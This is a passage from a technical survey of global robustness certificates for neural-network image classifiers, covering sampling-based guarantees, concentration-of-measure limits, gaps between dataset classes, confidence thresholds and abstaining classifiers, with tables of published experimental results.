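The square root allows for sampling error. Because the two bounds can fail separately, each gets half of γ, which raises the sample in the example from 6,824 to 7,042. With $p=0.1$, 964 of these inputs (13.7%) must lie above the threshold to guarantee that 10% of all inputs do. The certificate then guarantees only that fewer than 10% of confident inputs fail. Lowering this limit to 1% with the same $p$ takes α = 0.001 and about 85,000 samples.

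Blohm and colleagues use one set of sampled inputs to compute a curve of guarantees. For each confidence level, the curve gives the lowest robustness among sampled inputs with at least that confidence. For the one-number classifier at confidence 0.75, this would be slightly above 1.10. The curve is a step function. If it has $m$ steps, the probability that a new input is less robust than the curve's value at that input's confidence is below $m\alpha$. The curve stops at the highest permitted threshold, so inputs with confidence above it get no separate guarantee.

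### The experiments

Blohm and colleagues trained 40 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, half with standard training and half with TRADES, which trains on attacked images. They used two oracles in the main experiments. One was projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the network's slope in small steps until the label changes. The other was auto_LiRPA, a verifier that computes guaranteed but sometimes loose bounds. They also tried an exact verifier, Marabou, but found it too slow for repeated runs.

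With PGD, they set α = 0.0001 and $p=0.01$, which requires 989,534 samples to certify a failure rate below 1% among confident inputs. With auto_LiRPA, they used looser values, α = 0.0025 and $p=0.05$, which require 31,635 samples to certify a rate below 5%. In both cases γ was 0.01. They then checked each certificate on 10,000 test images, measuring the failure rate above each threshold and counting the images below the staircase.

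| Data and network | Parameters | Oracle | Runs passing, standard training | Runs passing, TRADES | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, feed-forward | 39,000 | auto_LiRPA | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 8 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 1.7 million | auto_LiRPA | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 245 |
| MNIST, feed-forward | 39,000 | PGD | 25 of 25 | 19 of 25 | under 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 272,000 | PGD | 17 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 5 to 133 |
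| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 9.5 million | PGD | 25 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 39 to 308 |

All 230 runs were done on a single desktop computer, and 211 agreed with their certificates. The other 19 failed mildly. In ten of them, the failure rate above every threshold stayed within the guaranteed limit, so those runs must have failed the staircase check instead. In the two groups that exceeded the 1% limit, the worst rates were 1.65% and 1.70%. Only a little over a hundred test images remain near the highest permitted threshold, so two fragile images are enough to produce such a rate.

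Blohm and colleagues trace most of the failures to particular portions of the data and exclude these, which leaves 5 failures in 180 runs. The diagnosis is reasonable, but someone relying on a single certificate cannot tell whether it came from one of those portions. They also claim in the abstract that their method characterises robustness better than leading sampling-based approaches. Their experiments compare oracles and training methods, but do not compare the method with a competing certificate.

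### Counting random changes

In this definition, only the starting input is random, and the oracle still searches for the worst change within ε. Other probabilistic certificates also draw the change at random, so they provide a much weaker guarantee.

The gRoMA tool of Levy and colleagues estimates, for each class, the probability that the network's score for that class changes by less than β, the limit on score changes from *Reluplex*, between an image of that class and a random neighbour within ε. For each image that the network classifies correctly, the tool samples neighbours, fits a normal distribution to the scores of the wrong classes, and uses it to estimate how often a wrong class would score too high. It then averages these estimates over the images. The method needs no access to the network's internals, but it assumes that the images represent their class and that the normal distribution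 fits even in its tail. Levy and colleagues support the second assumption with a statistical test.

Levy and colleagues applied gRoMA to a CIFAR-10 network with about 800,000 parameters, using 100 images per class, ε = 0.04 and β = 0.07. Each class took less than 21 minutes. Robustness scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. They conclude that airplanes are significantly more robust, but they had restricted that class to a single model, the Airbus A320-200, while the other classes remained varied. The 0.39-point gap is also small compared with the 5-point error they allowed.

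Even that error bound is doubtful. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent values is far from its expectation, provided the values stay within a known range. Levy and colleagues estimated the range from the scores themselves, taking it to be five standard deviations either side. If one assumes only that each score lies between 0 and 1, the inequality allows up to a 61% chance that the average over 100 images is more than 5 points too high.

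Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, treat both kinds of randomness more carefully. They draw the starting inputs from a probabilistic program, a generator that creates new examples of a class by making random choices in a structured order. Theirs produces handwritten characters in 50 classes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen had objected that nobody can formally describe the meaningful inputs, and such a generator partly answers this objection. If it produces only clear characters, it stays away from the true borders between classes, and a good network could in principle have no failures. This answer depends on the generator's quality, though, and Li and colleagues tested the approach only on characters.

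Their guarantee is of the PAC type ("probably approximately correct"), meaning that the estimated failure rate is within a chosen error of the true one with high probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error of one percentage point with 99% certainty requires about 26,500 samples. An error of 0.0001 requires 265 million, whereas a net at that level needs about a million. However, the estimate remains informative when some sampled inputs fail, while a net certifies a pair of thresholds only if none fail.

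Li and colleagues count an input as robust if at most a share $t$ of its neighbourhood gets a wrong or changed label, depending on the version of the definition. They plot the proportion of robust inputs against $t$. Random sampling cannot measure very small shares, so they use multi-level splitting, which starts with 200 random neighbours, keeps the tenth that come closest to changing the label, generates variations that are at least as close, and repeats. Each round reaches a part of the neighbourhood ten times rarer than the last. Because splitting is slow, they run it on only some of the characters. They predict the remaining shares from the average and spread of the margins around each character, and correct the predictions with a straight-line fit. The PAC proof covers plain random sampling but not this faster method, which they support with experiments.

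The calculation took just under two hours for 800 generated characters, 60 of which were measured by splitting. The network gave consistent labels on 95.0% of the characters at $t=10^{-5}$, on 86.4% at $10^{-10}$ and on 73.5% at $10^{-15}$. So about a fifth of the characters have neighbours with a different label that occupy between $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-5}$ of the neighbourhood. Ordinary random testing found none of the failures at the two smaller thresholds. The rarity of these neighbours gives little protection against an attack that follows the network's gradient, because such an attack doesn't search at random.

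Li and colleagues reply that defences such as randomized smoothing can handle rare failures. That is a reason to tolerate a small $t$ in a network that has such a defence, but it does not make an undefended network safe.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, replace the worst case with "tower robustness", the probability that the classifier gives the correct label to a random neighbour of a random input. They show that this equals ordinary accuracy on data with random noise added. A classifier could score 99.9% even if every image had an adversarial neighbour.

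To bound this probability, they test each image's random neighbours and ask whether the share of wrong labels is at most $q$. They use the exact binomial test at significance level γ, since common approximations become unreliable when errors are rare. With $q$ and γ both at 0.1, 22 correct neighbours in a row are enough to pass. If a share $A$ of the images passes, their lower bound on tower robustness is

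$$(1-q)\,\frac{A-\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

Even if every image passes, these settings give at most 73.6%. Lowering both settings to 0.01 raises the limit to 97.0%, so a developer who wants a better certificate has to run stricter tests. The denominator should be $1-\gamma$, and this sign error in the derivation makes the bound looser than necessary. More importantly, Mu and Lim take $A$ from 10,000 test images without allowing for sampling error, which could be up to about 1.5 points at 99% certainty.

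Mu and Lim compared six training methods on both image datasets. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, a method designed to withstand most random changes had the highest lower bound, just over 90.6%. Training against PGD attacks came second at slightly above 80%. A method that trains networks for deterministic certificates had one of the lowest bounds, even after Mu and Lim combined its certificates with their random tests. The choice between random and worst-case changes therefore affects which network looks best.

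### What the oracle can miss

An attack can only overestimate robustness. If PGD finds its nearest counterexample at distance 0.05, there may be another at 0.01 that it missed. Mu and Lim point out that accuracy under attack is likewise an upper limit on robustness. They add that a ranking of networks may change with the attack, especially if some of the networks were trained against it.

Blohm and colleagues acknowledge that the distance PGD finds is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and they define their guarantee "according to" an oracle. When that oracle is PGD, the certificate means that this attack would rarely succeed within ε on confident inputs. The comparison with test images can't reveal any overestimate of robustness, because it uses the same attack. All their CIFAR-10 certificates use PGD.

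The verifier auto_LiRPA may underestimate the radius, but it never overestimates it if its bounds are sound, so the probability bound also holds for the true robustness. However, it is much slower than PGD. On the small MNIST network, auto_LiRPA needed 8 minutes for about 32,000 samples, while PGD processed almost a million in under half a minute.

### When the sample does not match the inputs

Every one of these guarantees concerns the distribution that supplied the samples. Blohm and colleagues prove what happens if the real one differs. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the two, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The limit on the failure rate then rises from $\alpha/p$ to

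$$\frac{\alpha+\Lambda}{p-\Lambda}.$$

At the settings used with PGD, a distance of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and a distance of 0.005 raises it above 100%. The theorem covers the worst case, and a shift matters only if it changes the distribution of robustness and confidence, so the actual increase may be much smaller. But the user has to know Λ to apply the theorem.

The experiments themselves involve such a shift. Blohm and colleagues obtained nearly a million samples by adding random noise to images they had held back from training. For MNIST, they held back a fifth of the 60,000 training images, so each of these 12,000 originals appears about 82 times. The samples are independent draws from a distribution of noisy copies, not from the distribution of handwritten digits. A type of digit that makes up one in 10,000 has a 30% chance of being absent from 12,000 images, and adding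 noise to the others will not produce it. Treated as 12,000 independent images, the data would support an α of about 0.006, sixty times the value in the certificate. The good agreement with the test images is still empirical evidence that the curves are roughly right, but it is less precise than the formula suggests.

### Attackers do not sample

An adversary chooses which input to start from and how to change it. The certificate of Blohm and colleagues covers the second choice, since its oracle searches for the worst change. It therefore suits cases where the attacker cannot choose the starting input, such as when someone puts a sticker on an existing road sign. If the attacker can also choose the starting input, a failure rate of 1% gives little protection. A spammer can test thousands of messages in private and send the one that works. Chen and colleagues wanted guarantees over all inputs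 for this reason.

The probabilistic version also loses the main advantage of the asymmetric property, which forbids the earlier attack that turns a "cat" label with 60% confidence into a "dog" label with 95%. A certificate over likely inputs does not rule out this attack. The condition excludes the original picture because the classifier's confidence is too low, and the altered picture contains a pixel pattern that would almost never occur naturally, so it adds practically nothing to the failure probability. The operator sees a confident answer that the certificate appears to cover, but the 1% failure rate applies to natural inputs, not to those made by an attacker.

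## How much of the input space goes unclassified

The exempt zone is harmless only if it contains few of the inputs that the classifier will receive. Its volume is a poor measure of this, because a zone that fills almost the whole input space can contain no real images, and a small zone can contain most of the inputs the classifier will receive. Coverage, the share of inputs that receive a class and are not exempt, is therefore meaningful only for a stated distribution.

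### Two bands in the same cube

For grey-scale images of 28 × 28 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, the input space is the cube $[0,1]^{784}$. Each pixel can change by at most ε. Suppose a classifier answers "bright" if the brightness values add up to more than 392 and "dark" otherwise.

To measure volume, draw every pixel independently and uniformly. A pixel then has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, so the sum $S$ has mean 392 and standard deviation

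$$\sqrt{784/12}\approx 8.08.$$

With this many pixels, the sum is very nearly normally distributed. Changing every pixel by ε moves it by 784ε, so the classifier needs an unclassified band at least that wide to be globally robust. If the band is centred on 392, its share of the cube is

$$\Pr\big(|S-392|\le 392\,\varepsilon\big)\approx 2\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{392\,\varepsilon}{8.08}\Big)-1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. At ε = 0.01 the band extends 3.92, or 0.485 standard deviations, to either side and takes 37% of the cube. If every classified input must also be locally robust under the original classifier, the band doubles in width and takes 67%. At ε = 0.1 even the narrower band extends 4.85 standard deviations to either side, which leaves about one image in a million with a class.

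Now suppose the classifier's output depends only on whether the first pixel is above 0.5. At ε = 0.01, the unclassified band runs from 0.495 to 0.505 and fills 1% of the cube. At ε = 0.1, it fills 10%.

The two classifiers differ so much because an attacker can push all 784 pixels the same way, while random variations in the pixels mostly cancel. The attacker's effect on the sum grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but the natural spread of the sum grows only with the square root of that number.

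No classifier can do much better than the one that uses a single pixel, if its two classes are equally large. This follows from an inequality that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* If a region has volume $\Phi(a)$, the inputs within ε of it have a total volume of at least $\Phi(a+\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon)$. Two equal classes more than ε apart must therefore leave at least

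$$2\,\Phi\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon/2\big)-1$$

of the cube unclassified. That is 1.0% at ε = 0.01 and 9.97% at ε = 0.1, almost exactly what the single-pixel classifier needs.

The inequality also holds for straight-line distance, where the usual radii are much larger. At ε = 1.58, the larger radius Leino and colleagues used for MNIST, the formula gives 95%. A GloRo Net built with that radius is globally robust at twice the distance, which raises the figure above 99.99%. With ten classes, the network must either leave nearly the whole cube unclassified or assign nearly all of the rest to a single digit. Yet Leino and colleagues' network correctly classified and certified 62.8% of the test digits, so the volume of the ⊥ region is a poor guide to how the network performs on handwriting.

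### Concentration of measure

This effect is called concentration of measure. In a high-dimensional cube or sphere, for suitable distances, almost all of the volume lies close to any surface that divides the shape into two sizeable parts. Three papers from 2018 used this fact to argue that adversarial examples may be unavoidable, with different assumptions about where the data lie.

Shafahi and colleagues assume that the images of each class have a probability density on the cube. Let $U_c$ be the peak density of class $c$, where 1 would mean an even spread over the cube. If a classifier labels every input and gives class $c$ at most half of the cube, a random image of that class is misclassified or lies within straight-line distance ε of a different label with probability at least

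$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The paper prints $2\pi$ in the exponent, but its own inequality gives π. For an even spread, the formula gives 99.3% at ε = 1. But real images are far from evenly spread. If a class uses only half of each pixel's range, $U_c$ is at least $2^{784}$, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 13, nearly half the cube's diagonal of 28.

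Shafahi and colleagues also argue that higher dimension alone does not make classifiers more vulnerable. They enlarge MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions but leaves the task unchanged. Doubling the height and width doubles both the length of an image, as a vector, and the smallest change that can defeat every classifier. In their experiments, classifiers were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10 than on digits enlarged to about the same number of dimensions, which they attribute to CIFAR-10's more varied images.

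*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies classifiers that must tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.3. The paper proves that if a classifier errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions. For a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, this bound is 0.10, whereas two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. One of the networks tested made no errors on 20 million random points, but an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

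The theorem limits robustness only for classifiers that make errors. A rule that checks whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre makes none. A simpler network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on unlimited data also classified both spheres perfectly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a robust classifier for this dataset by linking nearby points.

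The spheres also show that the unclassified share of the volume can be very different from the unclassified share of the data. A classifier that outputs "inner" up to radius 1, "outer" from radius 1.3, and ⊥ in between is globally robust for every ε below 0.3 and classifies all of the data. But its ⊥ region fills all but a fraction $(1/1.3)^{500}$, or about $10^{-57}$, of the ball that the outer sphere encloses.

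Gilmer and colleagues tested whether a similar theorem could hold for MNIST by constructing a hypothetical set of errors. The set contained 1% of the digits, but the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows much more robustness than ordinary training achieves.

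The strongest of the three assumptions for this purpose comes from Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, because it concerns the data directly. They suppose that a generator turns a list of $d$ independent normal random numbers into an image, and that it is smooth. In the simplest case, moving the list by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share of images within ε of a differently labelled one is at least

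$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\varepsilon^2/(2L^2)}.$$

At ε = $2L$ this is 83%. A typical normalised image has length about $\sqrt d$, so a distance of $2L$ is small by comparison when $d$ is large and $L$ is moderate.

The same geometry limits how many inputs a globally robust classifier can classify. Two inputs in different classes must come from lists more than $\varepsilon/L$ apart, so with two equally common classes, the classifier must leave at least $2\Phi(\varepsilon/2L)-1$ of the generated images unclassified. This minimum is 68% at $\varepsilon = 2L$ and 4% at $\varepsilon = L/10$. If natural images came from such a generator, training could not reduce the unclassified share below this minimum.

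The argument depends on whether a smooth generator with many random inputs can describe natural images. Such a generator can turn any picture of a cat into any picture of a dog through a continuous series of images that all belong to the data distribution, so its classes have no gap between them. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if people are robust to small changes, then a generator of this kind cannot describe natural images.

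In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), Pal, Sulam and Vidal place the inputs in a ball of radius 1 and prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the data of at least one class are concentrated. The data of that class, apart from the small share that the classifier gets wrong or leaves vulnerable, must lie in a set that takes up at most $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ of the volume assigned to the class. With n = 784 dimensions and ε = 0.1, that fraction is about $10^{-34}$. They also prove a partial converse, that a robust classifier exists if the classes are concentrated on sets that hardly overlap even after each set expands by 2ε. This is consistent with the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which guarantees nothing when the peak density is high enough.

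The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) separates proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable from attempts to estimate how concentrated real datasets are. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist in convolutional networks with random weights. Because the result doesn't cover trained networks, it sets no limit on how robust they can be.

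### Distances between real classes

If real classes lie far enough apart, the unclassified band can fit between them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured these gaps in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). For each image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. The last column shows the smallest gap within the training set divided by 2ε, the distance two differently labelled images need between them for both to be locally robust.

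| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest gap, training to training | Smallest gap, test to training | Training gap ÷ 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Every gap exceeds 2ε, though the SVHN figure holds only after removing three of the 73,257 training images. These included a duplicate with conflicting labels, which alone would make the gap zero. Restricted ImageNet also had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

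Yang and colleagues prove that when the classes have such gaps, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It gives each input the class whose members come nearest to it. A ⊥ band halfway between the classes would then leave every real image classified, however much of the cube it filled. The digits show how this is possible. A typical MNIST image is mostly black, and its pixels add up to only about 100, some 36 standard deviations below the average for random images. Even the band that takes 99.9999% of the cube at ε = 0.1 starts at a sum of 353 and misses it. (The brightness classifier would of course call almost every digit "dark".)

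The measurements are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover finite samples. A larger sample would contain closer pairs, and Yang and colleagues say that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. The choice of distance also makes the classes look farther apart. A gap of 0.737 means only that any two digits from different classes differ by at least that much in at least one pixel, which may be at the edge of a stroke.

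A network may also fail to put the band in the gap between the classes. Yang and colleagues applied adversarial training, which fits a network to attacked images, to CIFAR-10. Under attack, the network classified about 93% of the training images correctly but only 43.5% of the test images. It had learned to keep its boundaries away from the training images, but this carried over to fewer than half of the test images. The best of their methods, which also switched off random neurons during training, reached 52.3% on the test images under attack.

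*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points to one possible reason, which is that an image can be far from every other class and still be nearer to one of them than to the known examples of its own class. Yang and colleagues' ideal classifier avoids this only because it has access to every possible member of each class.

Classes in other datasets are less well separated. *OCCAM* (2024) finds that images of different Tiny-ImageNet classes are typically some distance apart under several distance measures, but a non-zero gap is a much weaker condition than a gap of 2ε. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found that five contained examples with nearly identical features and different labels. In the worst of these, separating the classes by even a tiny gap required removing 32% of the examples. A globally robust classifier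 would have to leave many such examples unclassified or get them wrong.

Where there are gaps between the classes, a large unclassified volume can be an advantage. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who can move a network's internal representation of an input any distance, but only in a random direction. If the classifier labels the whole space, then for at least one class, nearly half of all directions lead to a different label. Their classifier resists the attack by answering "don't know" unless the representation lies within a set distance of a training example. A random line through a high-dimensional space rarely passes that close to an example of another class. Reducing the distance makes the classifier safer but leaves more genuine inputs unclassified.

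### Thresholds and the scale of the scores

Confidence thresholds can exempt every input without any visible change in the classifier. Divide all of a network's scores by 1,000. The highest score remains the highest, so every label and the accuracy stay the same, but softmax now receives scores that hardly differ. If the scores of a ten-class network never differed by more than 100, they now differ by at most 0.1, and the confidence is at most

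$$\frac{1}{1+9e^{-0.1}}\approx 0.109.$$

No input reaches any useful threshold, so the network has both the asymmetric and the symmetric property at every ε, even one large enough to allow a black image to turn white.

This can happen without bad faith, because engineers often divide scores by a constant to make confidence match accuracy, a step known as temperature scaling. Dividing them can turn a failed proof at τ = 0.75 into a successful one, even though the labels are just as fragile as before. Multiplying the scores has the opposite effect. If the one-number classifier uses $10x$ in place of $x$, its confident regions start at 0.11 instead of 1.10, and the symmetric property fails for every ε above 0.22.

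The margin threshold δ scales in proportion to the network's scores. If a network is robust for margins of at least 5, dividing its scores by 1,000 makes it robust for margins of at least 0.005, but the guarantee covers the same inputs. A low minimal bound, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define it, is therefore evidence of robustness only if we also know how large the network's margins usually are.

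Rescaling the scores does not change when the Lipschitz-based rule returns ⊥, because the Lipschitz constants shrink by the same factor. After division by 10, the earlier example with scores of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 still gets ⊥ from ε = 0.75 upwards. A GloRo Net can still return ⊥ too often, but rescaling can neither hide nor fix this.

Coverage removes the ambiguity for the other definitions too, because it measures the strength of the guarantee, which the threshold alone does not. At ε = 1.5, the one-number classifier needs τ of about 0.82 for the asymmetric property, or about 0.54 if its scores are divided by 10. In both cases, the protected inputs are those more than 1.5 from the boundary. They make up half of all inputs if inputs are spread evenly between −3 and 3, and 95% if the range is −30 to 30.

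### Confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that the confident region generally does not coincide with the region of real inputs. A ReLU network is linear within each activation pattern. As we multiply an input by ever larger numbers, the pattern eventually stops changing, and each score then changes linearly with the multiplier. Unless the top two scores have the same slope, the margin between them grows without limit and the confidence approaches 1. The one-number classifier behaves the same way, since its confidence at $x=20$ differs from 1 by about two billionths, whether or not its data include values near 20.

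*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that pixel values are bounded, so confidence on images stays below some maximum. That maximum can still be very high. For bounded inputs, Hein and colleagues train the network to give low confidence on noise images and on the nearby inputs where its confidence is highest. They report much lower confidence far from the data, with about the same test error.

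*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes. In ReLU networks, the extra class eventually dominates as an input moves away from the data. This class resembles ⊥, but a GloRo Net returns ⊥ where its margin is small, so it can still give meaningless noise a certified class if the margin there is large.

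Counting the random inputs from the cube that a classifier labels confidently is a poor way to measure coverage, because the inputs counted may all be noise while most real photographs fall below the confidence threshold.

### Which papers report coverage

The clearest figures come from Leino and Fredrikson's work on sets of classes, which reports the share of test images that receive ⊥ and, for EuroSAT, breaks that share down by class. The standard network returned ⊥ almost twice as often for highways as for the images overall.

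Leino and colleagues base their comparisons on VRA, which puts only a lower limit on coverage, because the network may also certify wrong answers.

Blohm and colleagues require the classifier to be confident on a minimum share of inputs as part of their certificate. They set that minimum to 1% with PGD, which would allow 99% of inputs to fall below the highest permitted confidence threshold.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen mainly report running times, bounds on the minimal δ, and the gaps between those bounds. None of these measures how many real images have a margin of at least δ. The lightweight check by Athavale and colleagues only rules out a guarantee that covers no inputs at all. One confident input is enough to pass it, even if coverage is close to zero and that input doesn't resemble any real data.

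Anyone claiming global robustness should therefore report the norm, ε, the threshold, and the share of a named test set that the guarantee covers, both overall and for each class. They should also report the accuracy on the covered inputs, since a stable answer can be wrong. Proving the property may take a verifier hours, but measuring coverage and accuracy only requires running the network once on each test image, counting the answers that pass the threshold, and checking how many of those are correct.

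## Whether declining to classify counts as a failure

Global robustness prevents a small change from turning one class into another, but a small change can still turn a class into ⊥. Coverage on ordinary test images therefore does not measure how many of those images would keep their class under attack. For example, the one-number classifier with ⊥ from −0.5 to 0.5 is globally robust at ε = 1. If inputs are spread evenly between −3 and 3, it gives 83% of them a class. But an attacker who can change an input by up to 1 can make the classifier return ⊥ for any input between −1.5 and 1.5, so only 50% of inputs are sure to keep their class.

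Researchers disagree about whether this forced abstention counts as a failure. The main theorems supporting a ⊥ output hold only if it doesn't.

### A wrong decision or no decision

*Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gives a medical example. A diagnosis model that may be under attack can return a notice that further tests are necessary instead of a diagnosis. The tests take time and money, but treating the wrong disease is worse.

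Rejecting an input can also do more harm than misclassifying it. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects an altered "speed limit 60" sign. The car may have no suitable response, and a person may have to take over. If the car would otherwise have read the sign as 50, it would only have slowed down a little. In that case, someone with a few stickers could cause more trouble by making cars reject signs than by making cars misread them.

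Laidlaw and Feizi also mention self-driving cars, but as a case where abstaining does little harm, because the car can avoid the object, stop or ask a human to take over. What happens after the classifier declines depends on the rest of the car, and the two papers make different assumptions about it.

One can express such judgements as penalties. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes methods that set a penalty for each error and each rejection from methods that fix either the coverage or the error rate and optimise the other. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and $c$ for no answer. If confidence equals the probability of being right, the classifier should decline whenever its confidence is below $1-c$. A threshold of 0.75 therefore makes sense if four unanswered inputs are as bad as one wrong answer. This calculation fails under attack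 because the attacker can choose inputs on which the classifier is confident and wrong.

### Errors that leave forced abstention out

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, use two measures of error. Let $x$ be an ordinary input with correct class $y$, and let $\tilde x$ be the version that an attacker has altered. Then

$$e_{\text{nom}}=\Pr\big(F(x)\ne y\big),\qquad e_{\text{adv}}=\Pr\big(F(\tilde x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\big).$$

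Abstaining (⊥) counts as a mistake in the nominal error but not in the adversarial error, so a classifier that always abstains has a nominal error of 1 and an adversarial error of 0.

For two classes, Al Makdah and colleagues prove that enlarging the ⊥ region while keeping the decision boundary fixed raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error. Because ⊥ counts as an error on ordinary inputs but not on altered ones, the larger region adds errors on ordinary inputs that were previously classified correctly and removes errors on altered inputs that were previously misclassified. They conclude that abstaining can improve robustness only by worsening nominal performance.

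This conclusion holds only if some ordinary inputs fall in the added region. The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues have no ordinary inputs between radius 1 and radius 1.3, so a classifier can return ⊥ throughout that gap without rejecting any ordinary input. It then no longer misclassifies an inner point that an attacker has moved out to radius 1.2. The trade-off therefore applies only where classes overlap or touch.

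A larger ⊥ region can reduce the adversarial error only because that error does not count ⊥ as a mistake. Al Makdah and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions are possible, and chose theirs so that neither always abstaining nor never abstaining would be best on both nominal and adversarial error. They also say that abstaining can be better than a wrong decision, but their nominal error counts the two equally.

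This convention is common. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) also counts ⊥ as an error when there is no attack, but not when there is one. But an operator who receives ⊥ usually can't tell whether someone altered the input, and the car stops either way.

### Declining near the boundary

Laidlaw and Feizi had used the same two errors in 2019 to study a simple rule, in which a classifier that is already fairly robust declines every input within a distance $w$ of its decision boundary. Nobody can compute that distance exactly for a large network, so they attack each incoming input and decline it if the attack changes its label by moving it at most $w$.

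They show how the two errors depend on $w$. Let $G(d)$ be the share of inputs that the original classifier gets wrong or gets right at a distance of less than $d$ from the boundary. For $w$ up to ε,

$$\text{natural error}=G(w),\qquad \text{adversarial error}\le G(\varepsilon-w).$$

The second formula holds because the attacker has to move the input across the boundary and then a further $w$ to leave the ⊥ region on the other side. In the one-number example with ε = 1 and $w$ = 0.5, the natural and adversarial errors are both 17%. The adversarial errors all start from inputs that the classifier declined to classify. For example, a change of 1 moves 0.4 to −0.6, which the classifier labels "negative". Global robustness in the ⊥ sense permits this. Widening $w$ to 1 removes these errors but raises the natural error to 33%.

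Laidlaw and Feizi then proposed Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), which adds ⊥ to the network as an extra class. On attacked training images, the penalty is small if the network assigns a high probability to either the correct class or ⊥. The network can learn which inputs to decline, and once trained, it doesn't need to run an attack on each input. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value.

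| Method | Correct | ⊥ | Wrong | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never declines | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| Boundary rule, $w$ = 4/255 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 29.2 |
| CARL, lower weight on attacks | 64.4 | 34.3 | 1.3 | 28.2 |
| Boundary rule, $w$ = 8/255 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 11.7 |
| CARL, higher weight on attacks | 52.8 | 46.5 | 0.8 | 12.1 |

CARL improved results under attack only slightly on this dataset. Its benefit was clearer on unaltered images, where it gave far fewer wrong answers at similar accuracy. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they depend on how good the attacks were. The boundary rule is especially hard to test because the classifier runs its own attack, and an attacker cannot easily compute the gradient of the result.

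### An attacker with no limit on distance

Balcan and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case for abstaining. They assume an attacker can move a network's internal representation, the list of $n$ numbers from which the last step computes the class, any distance along a random line. This assumption models networks in which a tiny change to an image can cause a large change in the representation.

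This attacker succeeds nearly half the time on at least one class against any classifier that never abstains. The proof starts with a ball around the origin, so large that the data lie very near its centre by comparison. At least one class fills no more than half of this ball. A second ball of the same size, centred on an example of that class, overlaps the first almost completely, so a random point in it has nearly a one-half chance of getting a different label. Choosing such a point means choosing a random direction and then a distance, and the attacker can choose any distance.

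A second theorem bounds the attacker's success against their nearest-neighbour rule, which answers "don't know" if no training example lies within a distance $r$. Let $D$ be the distance from the input to the nearest training example of another class, and let $m$ be the number of training examples. If $r$ is small enough compared with $D$, the attacker obtains a wrong class with probability at most about

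$$m\left(\frac{C\,r}{D}\right)^{n-1},$$

where $C$ is a constant. With 512 dimensions, 50,000 examples and $Cr/D$ = 1/2, the bound is below $10^{-149}$.

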